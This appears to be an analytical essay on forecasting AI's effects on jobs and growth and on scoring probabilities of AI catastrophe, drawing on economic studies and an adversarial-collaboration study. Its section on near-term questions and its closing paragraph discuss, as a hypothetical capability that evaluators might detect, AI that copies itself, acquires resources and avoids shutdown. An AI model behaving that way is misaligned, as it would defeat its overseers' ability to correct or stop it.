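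These steps can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems that customer support workers resolved per hour by 15%. Each problem then needs about 13% less labour. If firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the number of jobs is multiplied by

1.15^(η − 1)

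Here η is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

| Elasticity of demand (η) | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7% |
| 1 | None |
| 2 | +15% |

Two forecasters can therefore agree exactly about what AI does to productivity and still disagree about whether it creates or destroys jobs.

Even when the direction of an effect is clear, moderate uncertainty at each step of a forecast compounds. In this invented example, AI takes over some of the work in an occupation, and the true figure at each step could easily be the central estimate multiplied or divided by 1.4.

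| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI can do well | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of employers that adopt it | 43% | 60% | 84% |
| Share of that work they hand over | 43% | 60% | 84% |
| Share of the saved labour that becomes job losses | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| Jobs lost (the product) | 2% | 9% | 35% |

If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.4⁴, or 3.8. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2 (1.4 to the power of √4), which still gives a range of 4.6% to 18%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a very capable system would probably raise the first three figures together.

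Published estimates differ even more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20% for the whole economy over ten years, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), the expected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted a gain of less than 0.53% over a decade, according to *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025). With the same task share and labour share, his total would imply an average gain of under 5% on each affected task. His estimate is lower partly because he expected employers to find AI worth using for only about a quarter of the tasks it could affect.

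Law and public reaction are harder to include in such a calculation. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 US elections went against development. Fear of job losses is part of this opposition, so forecasts of AI's effects may slow the construction those effects depend on.

### How past forecasts turned out

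The best-known forecast of automation is often misquoted. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and other researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model based on those judgements to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and classed those above 70% as "high risk".

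Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might be able to do within perhaps a decade or two, and did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Many readers took their figure to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear, a forecast that is far from coming true, as total US employment has grown since 2013. The estimate itself is hard to score because no official statistic records whether a machine could do a job that a person still does.

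The result also depended on whether researchers assessed whole occupations or the tasks of individual workers. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues assessed workers' tasks and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Tasks can vary among people with the same job title. For example, one bookkeeper may spend half the day talking to clients while another rarely does.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more specific forecast in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The anonymous website crux research graph gives some of the reasons. The AI devices that US regulators have cleared assist radiologists rather than work alone, and a radiologist still has to sign the report and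 take legal responsibility for it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. His forecast was much more accurate about the technology than about its effect on radiologists' jobs.

Other forecasters expected too little change. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) notes that information technology was already driving a productivity boom by then. Expecting less change than enthusiasts do would therefore not have corrected every forecast.

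Since Frey and Osborne, researchers have built many exposure indices, which rate how much AI could affect each occupation. Most rely on expert judgement or task descriptions. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, instead measures exposure from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It compares changes in 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In heavily exposed occupations, it finds a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment.

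If that is right, exposure predicted lower pay but not job losses. But the decline in pay was largest among low-paid service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners showed no significant effect. Pay for low-wage work had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of this decline may be a return to normal. An exposure index can show where to look for effects, but forecasters need other evidence to predict what they will be.

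### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast the US economy. According to a summary on the website beSpacific, 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected yearly growth of 2.5%. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

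Karger and colleagues report that the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the economists expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The economists also forecast the share of adults who will be working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. Human Resources Director's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives their median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2% with slow AI progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario alone, the forecasts range from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61.0% at the 90th.

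That range covers 15.5 percentage points, but the medians for slow and rapid progress are only 4.2 points apart. If the ranges for the other scenarios were equally wide, learning today which scenario will happen would remove only about 5% of the variance in the forecast for 2050. If they were half as wide, it would remove about 14%. By the economists' estimates, most of the uncertainty is therefore about how the economy will respond to AI rather than how fast AI will improve.

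The economists may be wrong about this, since none of them has seen an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects growth scenarios from other research. In one, from Goldman Sachs, AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, or 0.68% a year. In another, from a theoretical model, machines can fully replace labour and output eventually grows by 18% a year. An economy growing at that rate would be 5.2 times as large after ten years, compared with 1.4 times at the economists' 3.5%.

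Many forecasts of job losses are also too vague to test. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million that depends partly on the pace of adoption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios for American jobs published by Anthropic. Scenarios like these help people prepare, but nobody can score one that has no probability attached. Goldman's economists expect little hiring and few layoffs in 2027, followed by more displacement "in subsequent years", as Cameron reports. Their forecast for 2027 will be testable within about a year, but they give no date or size for the later displacement.

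### Disagreement about what has already happened

A forecast of AI's effect is a claim about what AI causes, so scoring it requires knowing what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe that, so every estimate depends on what the researcher uses in its place. The figures in the table come from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026).

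| Estimate for the US | Size | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Missing white-collar jobs | 1.5 million | Growth from 2005 to 2019, extended |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | Nothing: a count of the reasons companies gave |
| Extra construction jobs linked to data centres | 319,000 | The wider trend in construction |
| Effect of building data centres on GDP | +0.3% | A simulation without the extra building |
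| The same, with the stock market boom | +0.6% | A simulation without either |

The white-collar figure comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups. They found about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued at its earlier pace. If annual growth after 2019 would have been just 0.2 percentage points lower anyway, almost a third of the gap disappears. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

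Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs has different faults. It misses jobs that employers never advertised, and it includes any layoff that a company chose to blame on AI. The total is about 5,000 a month, whereas the net loss in Goldman's own model was about 11,000 a month as of June. The reasons companies give can also change quickly. Lichtenberg reports that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that is unlikely to reflect an equal fall in AI's real effect.

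The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model and found that spending on data centres had a small effect on GDP because companies import most of the equipment. This spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that imports made up 75% of the increase, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. With an import share of 60%, the same arithmetic would give 0.5%. The model's other effects, such as higher interest rates, complicate this calculation, and the estimate leaves out any gain in productivity. Furman calls it the result of "just one model, not the definitive truth".

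Estimates of AI investment also depend on the baseline. Goldman says AI hardware investment is 2.1% of GDP above its 2022 level. Furman's figure is lower partly because he compares investment with its earlier trend, which would have kept rising after 2022.

Call centres should be an easier case to forecast, because AI can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries studied, call centre employment kept pace with other office work until the release of ChatGPT and then fell behind. But in the Philippines, the contact centre and business process industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025 to reach 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times, an increase of 3.7%.

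Both figures can be right. The Philippine figure covers more than call centres, and work may be moving there from richer countries. AI could encourage this by lowering language barriers, which the economist Emma Harrington suggests makes it easier for countries to trade labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026). Growth in one country doesn't refute that forecast, especially when the forecast has no deadline.

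A fall in employment doesn't confirm a forecast of AI job losses either. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), industry leaders blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. They may prefer such explanations, but Jamaica did have a hurricane.

Studies of young workers find clearer effects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, links the most AI-exposed degrees to a 5-percentage-point fall in new graduates' initial employment and a 13% fall in their earnings. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and overall employment. These results could both be right. If new recruits make up 5% of an occupation and employers hire 10% fewer of them, total employment in the occupation falls by only 0.5% in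 the first year.

### Questions that people can score

A causal forecast may be right without anyone being able to show it. This limit applies to checking forecasts rather than making them, but it also prevents forecasters from learning from their mistakes.

The simplest solution is to ask about something that a named source will measure. If the question is "Will AI destroy half of all call centre jobs by 2030?", people can disagree about whether AI caused the losses. "How far below its 2023 peak will Revelio Labs' count of call centre workers be in December 2029?" has a definite answer, as long as Revelio keeps counting in the same way. However, a forecaster could be right because a recession, rather than AI, reduced the count.

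Forecasting the difference between two groups removes the effects of some of these other causes. Suppose forecasters list the occupations most and least exposed to AI today and predict the difference in employment growth between them. If employment falls by 3% in the most exposed occupations and by 1% in the least exposed, the gap is 2 percentage points, and a recession that hurts both groups equally doesn't affect it. But higher interest rates might still change the gap by hurting software companies more than hospitals. AI could also affect the comparison group, for example if people who lose office jobs move into the less exposed occupations.

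Forecasters can also agree in advance on how to attribute effects to AI. For example, they could predict the result of running Furman's simulation on 2028 data with today's settings. Even those who think the model is wrong would then accept the score. But forecasters may become good at predicting the model's output instead of AI's effect.

Experiments come closest to measuring what AI causes. If a company gives an AI system to randomly chosen teams first, it can compare them with the teams still waiting. Forecasters could predict the result and be scored fairly. However, such an experiment can't show what happens when competitors adopt the same system and prices fall, so it misses some of the steps people disagree about most.

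### Does slow adoption make effects easier to foresee?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because people and institutions change slowly. Electricity is the usual precedent. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not gain most of the benefit until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and production around electric motors.

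If this is right, forecasting is easier, because next year will look much like this one and forecasters can study early adopters to see what may happen to everyone else. The evidence so far fits this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find small effects on jobs and productivity and think most of the transition is still ahead.

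People who expect much faster change, including the *AI 2027* team, doubt that past rates of adoption are a good guide, because those rates reflect how long people took to reorganise work around a new technology. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but a capable AI system might write the software, train the staff and plan the reorganisation that its own adoption requires. New firms could also start with AI and take customers from slower rivals.

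Recent data show how sensitive the timing of AI adoption is. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026 and that 28.2% expected to use it within six months. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of adoption (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow at a constant rate. The expected six-month rise would multiply the odds by 1.18. At that rate, adoption would reach 75% after 6.7 years, in 2033.

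But actual adoption was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. If they underestimate adoption by the same amount again, the share will reach 30.5%, and the curve will pass 75% after 4 years, around the end of 2030. An error of 2.3 points in a six-month forecast therefore brings the 75% date forward by almost three years.

Slow adoption also makes short-term forecasts easier and gives forecasters time to notice their mistakes, but it does not show how large the effects will eventually be. Someone in 1900 could have predicted the number of electric motors in 1901 quite well without foreseeing the modern factory.

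Small effects so far can't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain them. Measuring how quickly firms that already use AI give it more of their work would provide better evidence. Surveys that record only whether a workplace uses AI can't show this, because they count a shop that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot the same as a company that has rebuilt a whole department around AI.

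## Can probabilities for unprecedented events be checked?

Researchers can eventually compare a forecast about call centre jobs with a count of those jobs. They can't check in the same way whether AI has a 1% or 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, because there will be only one outcome, and it could occur under either probability. This limits how much anyone can learn about a forecast's accuracy, even if the forecast is excellent, whereas a hard ceiling limits how accurate the forecast can be.

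For repeated events such as rain, a 10% chance describes a frequency, but for a single event it describes a degree of belief. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. If no catastrophe happens, that hardly tests the forecast. A forecaster who said 1% had given that outcome a 99% chance and one who said 10% had given it 90%, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the two.

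### How many trials would it take?

Imagine that researchers could watch many independent worlds with the same chance of catastrophe, and wanted to know whether that chance was 1% or 3%. By the usual standards, they would accept a 5% risk of choosing 3% when the truth is 1%, and a 20% risk of the opposite mistake. The number of worlds they need is about

n = [(1.645 √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 240

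The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the two error levels. In 240 worlds, we would expect 2.4 catastrophes if the chance is 1% and 7.2 if it is 3%. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 260 worlds. Telling 1% from 10% would take 29 worlds. The trials must also be independent, so 240 countries using the same AI system would not count as 240 trials, because one flaw could affect them all at once.

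A forecaster could instead build a record on many kinds of rare event. But if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the error adds only (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. The table compares this with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

| True chance | Forecast | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic penalty |
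|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The Brier score penalizes a tenfold error about a 1% risk less than it penalizes giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. The logarithmic score penalizes these errors more, especially underestimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show how hard it is to detect overestimates of small risks. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that they never report less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or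 a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

These numbers are large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and the rest would add nothing to the comparison. A large enough project could therefore detect exaggerated forecasts of rare but familiar events, such as bank failures, but researchers couldn't collect 1,000 cases resembling an AI catastrophe.

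Good scores on ordinary questions also don't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. In *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Hannaoui (2026) warns that simple scores miss errors about extremes in fields like infectious disease, where a few weeks can account for much of the harm. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an increasing rate and may suddenly change course, such as cases in a simulated epidemic.

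### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted theory or a personal track record. Estimates of extinction from an asteroid impact can draw on the first two. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

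No set of past cases is comparable to an AI catastrophe. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no validated theory for estimating these probabilities. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on uncertain assumptions and don't address loss of control.

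The remaining basis for such a probability is personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if a forecaster who was good at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would still ask for evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

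The wording of the question can matter even more. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers discuss a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, enough to turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. One of the institute's employees thought the effect was probably weaker for experts and superforecasters, but had no measurement of it.

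Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because officials must be able to explain their reasons to the people they burden. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, which forecasters can check.

### Can a government do without an estimate?

Policymakers still have to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On average, the measure saves more than it costs if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure on cost grounds is acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not it states a number.

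Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that words such as "negligible" express an estimate just as numbers do, but readers can't tell what the estimate is. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, Hickman asks by how much. The objection is fair because doubts about numerical estimates apply equally to confident claims that the risk is low or that a policy would increase it.

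However, having to act on an estimate doesn't make it reliable. Hickman's example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, while news articles contradicted each other. Their success is weak evidence that forecasts for 2100 are reliable, because the invasion was only weeks away and forecasters could follow developments in the news.

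Numbers allow some checks that words don't. In another of Hickman's examples, someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They see a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and say such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes 1 in 100,000 to today's risk, which is ten times the total they stated. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting to see what happens.

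### Testing rival views with near-term questions

People who disagree about AI's effects by 2100 might also disagree about its effects by 2030, in which case events could soon show who understands AI better. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such near-term disagreements through an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 the researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

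Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their median estimates barely converged. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even with final estimates this far apart, distinguishing between them by the usual standards would require outcomes from eight independent worlds.

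The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows some of the median forecasts. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, or doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens, or doesn't |
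|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, or 22.8% | 1% | 1.0%, or 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, or 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%, or 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28%, or 16.7% | 5% | 1.0%, or 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, or 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%, or 0.12% |
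| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20%, or 23.8% | 20% | 0.12%, or 0.10% |

Among the questions due by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a question would teach someone with the formula

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here C is the near-term event and U is the catastrophe. D(p, q) is the extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting q when the chance is p, as in the earlier table of scores. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She would raise it to 28% if a near-term event happened, which she thinks is 35% likely, and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question of whether that event happens gives her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. For the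 typical participant, even the best question gave between 5% and 10%.

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic and a concerned participant whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant becomes much more worried. If it is no, the gap shrinks to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives yes a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

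0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

The question would therefore close only about 5% of the gap, partly because people with consistent beliefs can't expect to change their minds much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

Williams reports that AI helped solve both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so the mathematics question has in effect resolved as "yes". The sceptics gave this a higher probability than the concerned group did, so their Brier score is better, at 0.64 against 0.81. But neither group thought they would learn much about the risk from the answer. In the larger 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

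The conditional forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group considered whether AI would cause two deadly or very costly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Their median risk estimate if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The same event would raise their concern according to the first forecast and lower it according to the second. With only 11 people in each group, one or two changed answers can move a median, but a shift this large gives reason to doubt that participants knew how they would react.

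The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy within a thousand years. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and some of it can be tested by 2030.

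### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another way to score a long-range forecast before its outcome is known is to reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid bonuses partly on this basis. The idea is that if everyone investigates a question carefully and the evidence leads them towards the truth, the best way to predict the others' answers is to look for the true answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies.

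Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers works less well when there is little evidence to find. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to say 1%. The best way to earn the bonus is to predict 1%. If everyone says 3%, they all get perfect scores even if the true chance is 0.1%. Now that the tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can also use them to predict what others will say, so the estimates may converge without any new evidence.

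The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This may mean that they understood the evidence better, or only that they understood the other participants better. Agreement among experts is weak evidence when they share the same assumptions.

### Acting without a checkable number

Policymakers can sometimes choose well without knowing which estimate is right. In this invented example, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The last two columns show each option's cost plus the average remaining loss.

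| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Total if the chance is 0.12% | Total if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 200 |
| Modest measure | 5 | 40% | 5.7 | 125 |
| Drastic measure | 60 | 80% | 60.2 | 100 |

Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance is below 1.25%, the modest measure is cheapest between 1.25% and 13.75%, and the drastic measure is cheapest above that. A policymaker therefore only needs to know which range the chance falls in.

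Imprecise probabilities express an estimate as a range instead of a single number. With a range of 2% to 10%, the modest measure would be the best choice, but a range of 0.12% to 20% wouldn't rule out any of the three options. A range shows more clearly how little people know, although nobody can check its endpoints either. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the full spread of possible values because the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

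Robust planning looks for an option that does reasonably well across the whole range. One method compares each option with the best one at each end of the range and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could turn out 100 units worse than the best choice, the drastic measure 59 and the modest measure 25, so this method selects the modest measure. But if the catastrophe caused a loss of 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the same method would select the drastic measure. If the loss were unlimited, a tiny probability could justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

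They recommend a stricter kind of robust policy, one that helps even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might qualify, since it also protects against ordinary theft. The modest measure in the table would not, because it costs more than it saves if the chance is 0.12%. The rule therefore excludes some measures that would be valuable if the risk is high.

Another robust approach is to prepare to limit the damage. At an event described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued that disaster managers succeed if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. Officials can build emergency services without knowing which disaster will come, but such preparation would help little in a disaster that nobody survives.

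Early-warning indicators let policymakers wait for evidence before taking the costliest steps. Suppose evaluators would find a dangerous ability in 60% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and in 5% of the others. Finding it would raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 1.4%, and a concerned person's from 20% to 75%. They would still disagree, but in the example above both would now want to act, with the sceptic choosing the modest measure and the concerned person the drastic one.

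Evaluators can check whether the indicator has appeared, but nobody can check the probabilities of 60% and 5%. The warning must also come early enough to act on. Rosenberg and colleagues found that people may disagree about whether an indicator should make them more or less worried. Some concerned participants said they would worry less if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because the finding would show that the evaluations worked. A government that relies on an indicator therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do if the indicator appears.
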